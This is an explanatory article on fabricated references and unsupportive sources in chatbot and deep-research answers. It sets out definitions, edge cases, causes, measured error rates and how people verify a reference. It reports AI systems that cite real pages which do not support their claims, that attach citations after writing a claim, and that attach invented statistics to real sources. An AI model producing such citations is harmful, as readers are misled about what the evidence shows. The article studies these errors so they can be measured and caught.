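# Fabricated references and unsupportive sources in AI answers

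## What are the two ways a citation can fail?

Chatbots and search assistants that run on large language models, which learn to write from very large amounts of text, often cite web pages, journal articles or court cases in their answers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) defines a citation as a web address, bibliographic reference or attributed snippet meant to support a claim. Anyone who relies on a citation assumes that the source exists and that it supports the sentence beside it, but either assumption can be false.

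A fabricated reference is a citation to a work, case or web page that never existed. An unsupportive source is a real, findable source that does not support the claim it is cited for. (Other writers call this second error a misgrounded, misattributed or wrong-paper citation.) An existence check means looking the work up in a catalogue or registry and comparing the entry with the citation's title, authors and date, which takes no knowledge of the subject. A support check means opening the source and reading enough of it to decide whether it backs the claim. An unsupportive source passes the existence check and fails the support check, while a fabricated reference fails the existence check and has no text on which to do a support check.

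Aaron Tay, who heads data services at the library of Singapore Management University, points out that a database match can show that a paper exists but not that it supports the sentence citing it. He thinks unsupportive citations are harder to detect than fabricated ones, and *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI legal research tools, makes the same judgment about real cases that mislead. Testing this claim requires evidence of which errors readers and software actually catch.

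A search-augmented model is a language model that retrieves web pages or documents before or while it answers. A deep research agent runs many searches and then writes a long report with citations. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that researchers use to grade text, here to decide whether a source supports a claim.

### A working link to the wrong paper

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave language models unsolved biomedical questions and tools for searching medical databases, then checked first whether the sources cited in their answers existed and then whether they supported the claims. In response to a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, a model put vaccine efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 at about 91% and cited PMID 34407296. A PMID is the number PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, gives each record. This one belongs to a real ophthalmology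 study that never mentions a vaccine.

The claim itself is roughly right. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021), a report on the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, puts efficacy at 91.3% (95% confidence interval 89.0 to 93.2) over six months of follow-up among participants with no evidence of earlier infection. The model named the right trial in its prose. Jeong does not identify that trial, but this one would fit, and it's the kind of source the claim needed. The model's wording is still slightly off, because it wrote that efficacy "remained" at that level, while the investigators described a gradual decline.

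The citation passes the existence check because its number leads to a real article, but it blatantly fails the support check because the article is about something else. Two LLM judges from different developers rejected it, as did Jeong, who is not a clinician and graded a sample of citations without seeing the judges' verdicts.

A citation can also fail because its source doesn't exist. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 faulty citations that the detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One credits John Smith and Jane Doe with an article on avatar-based interaction in virtual environments, in a 2021 issue of an IEEE journal. The journal and volume are real, but the article isn't there, and the DOI (the permanent code that identifies a published article) and web address are also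 made up. There are therefore no findings to check against the sentence that cites them. Jeong's audit also found fabrications, mostly clinical trial registration numbers that one model had supplied from what it called "training knowledge" and that matched no registered trial.

Most support checks take more work than the ophthalmology one. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues defined the check formally in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A statement *s* is attributable to the passages *P* that a system offers as its source if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". Their running example is a chatbot exchange about George Harrison's first solo album, in which the system's last reply is "he was 25 years old".

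The first step is to work out what that reply means in context, which is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The next is to compare this with the source, an encyclopedia paragraph that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't give his age, so the hearer has to subtract, and also has to assume that "his debut solo album" means Harrison's. Rashkin and colleagues accept this as support. They also list harder cases, such as a total running time for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy where the source gives only the length of each film, so the hearer must know which films make up the trilogy and add the three numbers. Whoever runs the check has to choose how much inference to allow and how confident to be.

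### Cases near the line

Plenty of bad citations are neither clean inventions nor clean mismatches. The table sets the common ones against both checks.

| Case | Exists? | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | No | No; there is nothing to read |
| Unsupportive source | Yes | No |
| Corrupted reference | Yes, but some details are wrong | Possibly, once the reader finds the work |
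| Stale link | It did, but the address is dead | Possibly; an archived copy may settle it |
| Invented reference whose DOI opens an unrelated paper | No; the DOI belongs to another work | No |
| Invented quotation from a real source | Yes | Not as quoted |
| Partial support | Yes | In part, or only a weaker version |

A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets some of the details wrong. Ansari's example is a citation of a paper on a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. The citation omits two authors, adds someone who had no part in the paper, and gives the venue as EMNLP 2023 instead of ICLR 2024, but the title is right and a determined reader will still find the paper.

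Researchers disagree about whether a reference like that counts as fabricated. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, treated a reference as real if they could trace it to a publication that closely matched its title and authors, even when the volume, page numbers or DOI were wrong. By that rule, the MuSR citation is probably real but contains errors, since three of its four listed authors are correct. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking scientific references, is stricter. It divides a citation into five fields (title, authors, address or identifier, venue, year) and counts it as a hallucination if no authoritative record matches all the essential ones. Read literally, that definition makes the MuSR citation a hallucination.

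*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of reference lists in computing-education research, counts a reference as fabricated only if its bibliographic information is verifiably made up, so a reference that omits authors or a venue doesn't count as long as the rest is correct and identifies the work. Tay would also exclude references with a slightly wrong year, an error that often comes from a defect in a database such as Google Scholar rather than from a language model. Two studies using different definitions could therefore report different numbers of fabrications in the same bibliography without either being wrong.

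A stale link is a web address that once worked. A reader who clicks on it can't tell it from an invented address, because both produce an error page. Rao and colleagues separate the two by checking whether the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, holds a copy from any date. They class the link as stale if it does and as hallucinated if it doesn't. The method is sensible, but the archive has gaps, so a real page that it never copied will be classed as hallucinated.

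The trickiest case is an invented reference with a working identifier, which Ansari calls identifier hijacking. One citation in his set lists five authors and the title "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", but its preprint number opens a real paper with a completely different title and different authors. Linardon and colleagues found the same problem with DOIs in literature reviews they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write. These references are still fabricated, because the papers they describe do not exist. A check that only tests whether the link opens will miss them, so it also has to confirm that the identifier leads to the cited work.

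This is close to the vaccine example, where an identifier also opened an unrelated paper, but the text around the number differs. If the PMID is the whole citation, as in Jeong's audit, then the cited source is the ophthalmology study, which exists but doesn't support the claim. If the model had attached the same PMID to the vaccine trial's correct title and authors, the reference would be corrupted, and with an invented title and authors it would be fabricated. (Since the model did name the right trial in its prose, a strict reader might already call the vaccine citation corrupted.) The same wrong number can fall into any of the three classes, which matters when a study checks only identifiers.

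A similar problem occurs in case law. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting errors in legal citations, has a category for citations that combine the name of one real case with the reporter citation (the volume and page where the decision appears) of another. No case matches both, so there's no source to check for support until someone works out which case the writer meant. Another category covers citations to the correct case with the wrong page number, where the support may be a few pages away.

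Invented quotations are easier to classify. Rao and colleagues describe snippets in quotation marks that do not appear on the cited page. Quoting a source implies that it contains those exact words, so an invented quotation is false even when the source agrees with the general point. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), on checking student dissertations, groups fabricated and selective quotation with misattributed findings. In all three, the paper exists and its bibliographic details are valid, but the text doesn't support the claim. Searching a catalogue will never reveal these errors, while searching the full text will reveal an invented quotation but not a selective one.

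Partial support is probably the least clear-cut category in the table. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, gives the example of an answer that cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) for a 30-day deadline. The rule is real and relevant, and it sets a 30-day deadline for appeals in ordinary civil cases. But the claim is too broad as a statement about appeals in general, because the deadline is 60 days when the United States is a party.

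Graders differ on how to handle partial support. Jeong's LLM judges could choose yes, partial or no, and only a "no" counted as a wrong-paper citation. But the partial verdicts included sources that were tangential, studied the wrong population, or had findings that pointed the wrong way. A source whose findings point against the claim doesn't support any part of it and should count as unsupportive. Where a grader draws this line can change the measured error rate a good deal.

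### A bad citation is not a false claim

Whether a citation supports a claim doesn't determine whether the claim is true. The vaccine answer was about right even though its citation was useless, and some false answers have citations that support them. If the encyclopedia paragraph had wrongly put George Harrison's birth in 1940, an answer giving his age as 28 would be false but would still pass the "According to *P*" test, because he was 28 according to that paragraph. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately designed the test to avoid judging whether statements are factual, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation.

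*Hallucination-Free?* also separates the two questions, but its headline measure combines them by counting an answer as hallucinated if it is either incorrect or misgrounded. In one of its examples, an answer about abortion law links to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned, but the law in the answer comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2022. A lawyer who checked only that the linked case was real and still standing would find nothing wrong. Confirming a claim from general knowledge doesn't show that the cited source supports it, and finding the claim in the source doesn't show that the claim is true.

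Support and source quality are harder to separate in law. A blog post, a dissent, an agency's FAQ page and a controlling statute do not justify the same kind of claim, even if all four contain the same sentence, according to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*. A dissenting opinion can state a proposition word for word, and so pass the "According to *P*" test, without being legal authority for it. Being exact about the claim solves this problem. The dissent supports an answer that attributes the view to the dissenting judge, but it is an unsupportive source for an answer that presents the view as the law.

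## Why do AI systems make each error, and how often?

A language model with no search tool cannot look up sources. It writes a reference the way it writes any other text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, and the software picks one of the more likely ones. A question about neural networks makes the surname "Vaswani" likely, which makes certain title words likely, and the title makes "NeurIPS" a likely venue. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, attribute fabricated references to this process. Citations follow rigid templates, so the format is correct whether or not the work exists.

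### Why famous papers fare better

No step in this process checks the finished reference against a record of real publications. This hardly matters for a famous paper, because its authors, title and year appear together in so many training documents that the true continuation is also the most probable one. The details of a rarely cited paper appear in far fewer documents, so the most probable next token may instead be one that is typical of the field.

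Small error rates also compound. Suppose a reference takes 30 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 0.99, independently. The whole reference is then right 0.99^30 of the time, or about 74%. At 0.95 per token, it's 21%. Real tokens are not independent, because once a title has gone wrong, the rest of the reference tends to follow the wrong title. So an invented reference usually has a journal and a year that suit its subject.

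Identifiers are the hardest part of a reference to get right, because a PMID's digits can't be worked out from the title. Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023), in *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT for references on a medical topic. It gave five titles of papers that did not exist, with PMIDs that belonged to unrelated papers. When they asked again, it gave the same titles with different years and different wrong PMIDs.

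The evidence that AI systems cite well-known papers more reliably is indirect, because an invented work has no citation count. Rao and colleagues review several pieces of this evidence. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), Algaba, Holst and colleagues had GPT-4o write 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Between 40 and 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field. Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, but 28 to 29% on binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied less.

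Xu and colleagues ran the same prompts several times and found that real references recurred more often than invented ones. The most frequently repeated references were to famous papers, such as those that introduced NeRF in computer graphics and U-Net in computer vision.

They also found that the invented share rose with the publication year, from 28% of references dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025. Part of the rise is probably due to fame, because recent papers have had little time to gather citations. But a model also can't recall a paper that came out after its training data ends, however famous it becomes, so the trend by year isn't clean evidence for either cause.

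### Error rates from memory

In an early study, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for references on 42 topics from many disciplines. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Of the real references, 43% from GPT-3.5 and 24% from GPT-4 were corrupted, with substantive errors such as a wrong volume or page number. So only about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of such errors. The fabricated references always named a real journal, and they included hyperlinks more often than the real ones did (18% against 5%).

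Both models are long out of date. Xu and colleagues tested 13 newer ones from 2024 and 2025 in 40 fields of computer science, asking for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time. Their software searched for each title in bibliographic databases and then on the web, and rejected the reference if it found no title at least 90% similar. It rejected half of the 331,809 references it could read. The rejection rate ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 22%, GPT-5 at 51% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59%. The researchers checked 400 rejected references by hand and found eight that the software had wrongly rejected.

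Xu and colleagues gave the models online search in half of the runs, and the range of 14% to 95% pools both conditions. They saw no consistent effect of search across models and concluded that the models are limited by what they have learned about the literature. This is surprising, because a model that has found a paper only needs to copy its title. However, they also told the models to reason step by step in the runs with search, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. A model with a search tool also may not use it, or may not copy what it finds.

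This benchmark measures less than the headline range suggests. It passes a reference with the right title and the wrong authors, and it fails a real paper if the title is badly garbled. The requests were for lists of papers in a field, not evidence for a claim, so the benchmark couldn't detect unsupportive sources.

### What goes wrong once the system can search

A search-augmented model sends a query to a search engine and receives results, usually with titles, addresses and some text. The software adds these to the model's input before the model writes its answer. If the software restricts citations to pages the system has opened and fills in their addresses itself, the model can't invent an address. WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, collected its references from pages it had visited.

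A system that lets the model write the address as ordinary text can still produce invented addresses, because the model may rebuild the address token by token instead of copying it. Rao and colleagues suspect that agents blend patterns from several retrieved addresses into a new one that looks right. They can't test this without access to the internals of the commercial systems, but the dead links provide some evidence. Four OpenAI search models in their audit produced about 109 dead addresses in total, and the Wayback Machine had no copy of any of them. A system that copies from a slightly outdated index should sometimes cite pages that have since disappeared. OpenAI's deep research agent did cite such pages, and 65% of its dead addresses had once worked.

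A swapped identifier gives a working link to the wrong paper, as in the vaccine answer that cited an ophthalmology paper. The model named the right trial in its prose, so Jeong treats the error as a failure to connect a claim to its source rather than a failure of reasoning. The model might have recalled a wrong identifier or picked one up from a neighbouring search result. Software can mix up labels too. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) found a deep research system whose final reports sometimes cited an internal note's number instead of a web page's number.

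The most common reason AI systems cite unsupportive sources is probably that they choose sources by topic. A search engine returns pages about the subject of a query, but a claim usually contains something narrower, such as a percentage or a date, that most pages on the subject don't mention. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge scored whether each cited page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. According to the judge, 94% of GPT-5.4's citations led to a page on the right topic and 48% led to a page that supported the claim, so at least 46% were on topic but unsupportive.

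A model sometimes writes a claim from what it learned in training and then looks through the search results for a source to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls such citations "post-rationalized" and reports that they made up as many as 57% of citations in the output of systems with retrieval. A source attached afterwards may still support the claim, so this figure isn't an error rate. But the source had no influence on the claim, so any match between them depends on how well the model chose the source.

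In an extreme case, the system doesn't search at all. Jeong gave three models ten biomedical search tools, and DeepSeek-V4 answered 31% of 1,969 questions without using any of them. Any citation in those answers must have come from the model's memory.

The last mechanism is merging sources. In a long report, the model may take a number from one page and its explanation from another but cite only one of them, or it may join two findings into a conclusion found on neither page. Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* that their system's remaining citation errors came mainly from unsupported connections of this kind and from inaccurate paraphrase, and seldom from invented sources.

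### Which component makes the mistake

Deep research agents split the work among several model instances, so errors can arise at more points. Hirsch and colleagues examined three open-source systems that led a public ranking in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. In each, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes cited notes from the searcher's output, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. AI-Q also has a planner that drafts the outline, and MS-Agent has a reporter that writes one chapter at a time.

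The researchers used an LLM judge to compare each sentence a component wrote with the input that component had received. If the input did not fully support the sentence, it counted as a hallucination. If the input supported the sentence only when passages without citations were included, the component had relied on uncited material. Finally, the judge checked the sentence's own citations. A sentence with none counted as uncited, and one that drew on two pages but cited only one counted as insufficiently cited.

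They applied this test to 20 research questions, with up to ten sentences per component for each question. The table shows the share of sampled outputs with a mistake.

| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, excerpts copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | no figure |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Planner | 22.0% | no figure | no figure |
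| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | no figure | 61.6% | no figure |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The row for written summaries shows that merging pages raises the error rate. MS-Agent's and TrajectoryKit's searchers summarise one page at a time, while AI-Q's summarises all the pages from a query together and has a far higher error rate. The comparison isn't perfect because the systems also run different models. TrajectoryKit uses a small model throughout, and its single-page summaries were much worse than MS-Agent's.

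Hirsch and colleagues also traced faulty sentences in the final reports to their origin. They attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator, even though its researcher makes mistakes far more often. One reason is that not everything the researcher writes reaches the report. The method also makes this result more likely, because it starts at the final report and stops at the first component that fails its test. If the researcher invents a statistic and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. In MS-Agent, they attributed 52.6% of errors to the orchestrator and the rest to the reporter.

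The systems also made different kinds of errors. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q were missing or incomplete citations. Hallucinations made up about 31% of all errors in AI-Q's reports and 95% in TrajectoryKit's. A hallucination here is a claim that goes beyond the component's input. If it cites a real page, that page is an unsupportive source. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly attached made-up precise statistics to real sources. Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the underlying model explains the difference between the systems better than the arrangement of components, but they did not test this by running the same system with different models.

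Tests of two small changes to AI-Q somewhat support the diagnosis. In one version, the orchestrator read excerpts from the pages instead of the researcher's notes. In the other, it was instructed not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, each change raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70%. The standard errors are around four points, so the gain could be partly noise. Citation precision also rose, from 87.6% to 94.1% with the excerpts and to 91.0% with the instruction.

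The judge is a language model, GPT-5 mini. Human annotators given the same task agreed with it on 76% of 50 sentences. This agreement is high enough to show that merging is riskier than copying, but not to distinguish components a few points apart.

### How often systems invent an address

Rao and colleagues tested whether about 23,000 web addresses cited in existing AI answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English still opened. The answers came from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses were dead, and 3% to 13% were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, so this second group had probably never existed.

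Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had the lowest rate of probably invented addresses, at 3.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest, at 13.3%. No other system exceeded 8.8%. Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents invent addresses more often than simpler search models, 10.7% against 4.8%, but they tested only two agents, and Gemini supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. The agents' higher rate comes from Gemini alone, so it is weak evidence about agents in general.

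A larger set of 168,021 addresses came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which answered questions written by experts in 32 fields. Rao and colleagues give only the share of dead links of every kind for this set, which was 8.2% overall. The share varied widely by field for some models. Claude's was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. GPT-5.1's share of 8.5% depends on counting all its Reddit addresses, which made up 18% of its total, as live. Reddit blocks rapid automatic checks, so the researchers opened some of these addresses by hand and found that they worked.

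The archive test can count a real page as invented if the archive missed it. It can also count an invented address as stale, because some websites return a page for any address under their domain, and the archive may have saved one. Rao and colleagues call their rates of 3% to 13% lower bounds, partly because they left out links that blocked automatic checks, a few of which may be dead. When they reopened 600 links that their software could not classify, 11% were dead. But that check doesn't measure how many real pages were counted as invented, so the rates are better read as approximate than as lower bounds.

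Rao and colleagues also counted web addresses without looking at the titles beside them. Their count of invented addresses may therefore include some corrupted references, and it leaves out any fabricated reference whose link opens.

### How often a real source fails to support the claim

Jeong checked whether cited sources existed and whether they supported the claims, using the same answers for both checks. The answers came from GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, three open-weight models, which anyone can download. Of the 4,863 identifiers the models cited, about 35 (0.7%) matched no record. Jeong's first count was more than ten times higher because it treated temporary database failures as missing records. GLM-5.1 invented about 15% of its identifiers, while the other two models stayed below 0.5%.

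An LLM judge then read the title and abstract of each real source and decided whether it supported the claim. GLM-5.1 judged 15.9% of 4,649 citations unsupportive, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 judged 10.6% of 4,745 unsupportive. Both judges ranked the same model last.

| Model | Real citations | Unsupportive (GLM-5.1 judging) | Unsupportive (Opus 4.7 judging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
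| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |

DeepSeek-V4 supplied 72% of the citations, so the overall rate mostly reflects that model. The unweighted average of the three models' rates is about 30%, but it depends heavily on GLM-5.1's rate, which is based on 97 citations. The error rate depends on the set-up too. Jeong also had a language model write reference answers for the benchmark, and nearly all of their PMIDs were real, but about 74% were unsupportive. These results don't cover the best-known commercial assistants.

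Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models a web search tool and research questions. All six researchers work at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, and none at a company whose models they ranked. They used a parser to extract every citation from the resulting reports, fetched the cited pages, and scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim. For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. Support scores ranged from 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) for the 11 commercial models, and from 24% to 51% for the three open-weight ones.

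Onweller and colleagues state that they used 130 questions, but every success rate they report is a multiple of one thirtieth, and several, such as 83.3%, can't result from 130 questions. Each model may therefore have answered only about 30. They don't name the model they used as a judge, and although people reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts, they don't report how often the reviewers agreed with it.

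Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on how many tool calls (searches and similar actions) a model could make. GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% with a limit of two calls to 17% with a limit of 150, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. They report an average fall of 42%, meaning percentage points. Scores for working links and on-topic pages stayed at or above 92% at every limit.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, and the merging errors in AI-Q make that plausible. But GPT-5.4's score didn't fall steadily. It dropped 33 points between two and ten calls, stayed between 36% and 46% up to 100 calls, and dropped again at 150. They give no sample sizes here, and an answer based on two calls probably contains few citations, so the high starting scores could come from a few cases. More searching presumably also produces a longer report with more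 specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment shows that extra searching didn't improve support in these two models, but it doesn't isolate the cause.

### Why estimates of support disagree

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent and 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from that benchmark, but their best model scored 77%. The two studies tested different models and also used different measurements. The table compares what each group counted.

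| Study | What the graders counted | What the judge read | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepResearch Bench* | Claims with a cited page | The cited page | 78% to 94% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentence and source pairs, including earlier uncited sentences | The page, fetched again | 39% to 77%, commercial models |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Citations in AI-Q's reports | Pages the system had saved | 88% |
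| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences in AI-Q's reports that need a citation | Pages the system had saved | 65% |
| Jeong | Citations | Title and abstract | 84% or 89%, depending on the judge |

The two rows for AI-Q describe the same reports. The 88% is citation precision, and the 65% is citation recall, which also counts a sentence with no citation as a failure. A reader who doesn't know which measure a number refers to could easily think the system is much better or worse than it is.

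Strictness in grading matters even more. Jeong did not count partial support as an error. GLM-5.1 judged 46.7% of citations partially supported and only 37.4% fully supported, so counting only full support as a pass cuts the pass rate from 84% to 37%. Onweller and colleagues allowed only pass or fail, and told the judge to fail a claim if the source contradicted it, left it out, or made it uncertain. Their scores were lower, as one would expect from that rule.

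The verdict can also depend on how much of the source the judge is given. An abstract may omit a result that the full paper reports. Jeong gave the judge the full text for 149 citations, and 16.1% were still judged unsupportive, so the use of abstracts doesn't seem to explain many of the unsupportive verdicts in that audit. In the PwC study, the judge of topical relevance was given at most 5,000 characters of a page. Onweller and colleagues state no limit for the support judge, but if the same limit applied, a figure halfway down a long document would have counted as missing.

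The measured error rate also depends on which sentences a citation is taken to cover. Onweller and colleagues' parser assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it as well. If a four-sentence paragraph has one citation at the end, and the cited page supports only the last sentence, a grader who checks only that sentence scores the paragraph one out of one, but the score is one out of four under the parser's rule. The rule is reasonable, since many readers would take the citation to cover the whole paragraph. But it penalises a model that cites once per paragraph relative to one that cites after every sentence, so it could affect how models rank as well as their measured error rates.

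Human checks don't settle which figure is right. In Jeong's spot-check, the human grader flagged fewer citations than either LLM judge. Agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.29 between the grader and one judge, 0.51 between the grader and the other, and 0.755 between the two judges. The judges could agree because they share a bias, and a grader without clinical training might miss real errors, so it's unclear whose count is closer to the truth.

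### Has search replaced one error with the other?

The difference between the 55% from 2023 and the 0.7% in Jeong's audit may not be due to search, because the models, subjects and requests all differed. Jeong also reports that a 2026 study of mathematical writing found about 54% of references fabricated, so some rates are still high.

Comparisons within one study are better evidence, but they conflict. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, found that models without web access gave valid links only 40 to 70% of the time, while models with retrieval avoided inventing them. Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from turning on search and step-by-step reasoning together. Copying links from search results probably helps, but Gemini's 13.3% shows that a system can search and still invent many links.

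There is no baseline for unsupportive sources, because neither Walters and Wilder nor Xu and colleagues measured whether the real references supported the claims they were cited for. Search may have made unsupportive sources more common, or it may only have made them a larger share of the remaining errors. A model that once invented a paper for a weak claim may now cite a real page on the same topic, which would replace a fabricated reference with an unsupportive source and leave the claim no better sourced.

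In audits of recent systems that can search, unsupportive sources were much more common than invented identifiers or unreachable links. Jeong's judges found 14 to 21 unsupportive sources for every invented identifier. In the PwC study, dead or blocked links made up less than 6% of the commercial models' citations, while the judge rejected 23% to 61% for lack of support. Correcting for a strict judge could shrink the gap in the PwC study considerably, but the gap in Jeong's audit is too large for any plausible correction to reverse. The newest models in these audits include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4, and rates for models released since mid-2026 could be higher or lower.

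## How do people find out that a reference does not exist?

People check whether a cited work exists by searching for it, and they can stop once they find it. If they find nothing, they have to decide whether the work was made up or the search missed it, and that decision takes most of the effort.

### Looking the work up

Linardon and colleagues checked each of the 176 references GPT-4o had written, starting with a search of Google Scholar. If nothing matched, they searched for the full list of authors, in case those people had published something similar, and then for the full title. They repeated this in Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat, a catalogue of library holdings. Finally, they went to the journal volume and issue named in the reference and used the publisher's own search page. They called a reference fabricated only if all these searches failed, which happened with 35 of them.

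The last step, checking the cited pages, is the most decisive because a journal issue has a fixed table of contents. *Testing Our Foundations* reproduces a reference to "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", supposedly on pages 36 to 42 of the proceedings of a 2020 conference. No article in those proceedings begins on page 36. An incomplete database could explain a missing title, but not why the cited page belongs to something else.

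If the title does turn up, the checker still has to compare the authors, venue and year. The same researchers found a reference to a real paper about solving programming exercises with an AI assistant, but it gave the wrong year and listed three authors who had not written the paper. The researchers could find no record of those three publishing together. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), an audit of papers from language processing conferences, counted a reference that resembled a real paper as fabricated only if at least two of the main details were wrong.

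A familiar author's name is weak evidence that a reference exists, because language models can attach the names of real, well-published researchers to papers they invent. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined references whose titles could not be traced, in papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post manuscripts before peer review. When these references named identifiable researchers, those researchers had on average 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references.

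People use the same procedure to check court cases and web pages, but they search different catalogues. For a court case, they look up the docket number or reporter citation in court records or a case-law database, and compare the parties, court and date with those in the reference. If a web address no longer opens, they can look for a copy in a web archive.

### A link that opens

A working link doesn't show that a reference exists, because the link may open a different paper. GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the 35 fabricated references that Linardon and colleagues found. Twelve of the DOIs didn't work. The other 21 (64%) were valid but opened unrelated journal articles.

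Real references can also have bad DOIs. Of the 135 real references whose DOIs the researchers could assess, 51 had a wrong or invalid one. A bad DOI is therefore a reason to search for the title, not proof of fabrication. These numbers all come from one model and six short literature reviews on mental health, so the exact proportions may differ for other systems.

When the DOI in a fabricated reference opens the wrong article, the mistake is not always obvious. Safrai and Orwig (2024), in *Utilizing artificial intelligence in academic writing*, had GPT-4 write a review of fertility preservation in men and boys, their own specialty. One of its invented references named real researchers in the field, and the DOI opened a different paper that was also about fertility preservation. A reader who checked only the paper's subject would have missed the error. Safrai and Orwig thought the reference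 could mislead even an expert.

Ansari recorded a main and a secondary defect for each of the 100 faulty NeurIPS citations. The main defect was a wholly invented citation in 66 cases and a mixture of real and false details in 27. An identifier borrowed from another real paper was the main defect in only 4 citations but the secondary defect in 29. Ansari did the coding alone and the categories are not sharply separated, but links to other real papers were clearly not rare in that set.

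### When the search finds nothing

Sakai and colleagues provide the best evidence on how reliably a failed search identifies a fabricated reference. Their software extracted references that mentioned arXiv or the main language-processing conferences and searched for the titles in four databases. It flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers because no title in the databases was at least 90% similar. The researchers checked the flagged papers by hand and found a fabricated reference in only 295 (10%).

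Papers with more flagged references were more likely to contain a fabrication. Among papers with a single flagged reference, 123 of 2,256 (5.5%) contained one. Among papers with four flags, 17 of 28 did, and so did all ten papers with nine or more. Several missing titles in one reference list are therefore much stronger evidence than a single missing title. Many of the false alarms came from software misreading PDFs, so a person typing in titles should get fewer. But false alarms were also common in Xu and colleagues' audit of 56,381 computing papers, where manual checks upheld only 739 of 2,530 flagged citations.

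Many real works are hard to find, for ordinary reasons:

- Databases often hold one record for a whole book, so a search for a chapter title finds nothing. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, an audit of biomedical papers, left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed number, which were mostly websites, books and reports from outside academic publishing.
- A citation to a work in another language may carry the writer's own English translation of the title, which matches no catalogue entry. Some non-English journals are missing from the big databases altogether.
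- Stale links can pass for invented addresses when no archive has a copy of the page.
- Titles change. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, who audited four conferences on high-performance computing, had to look through earlier versions of preprints because authors had cited a title that was later revised.

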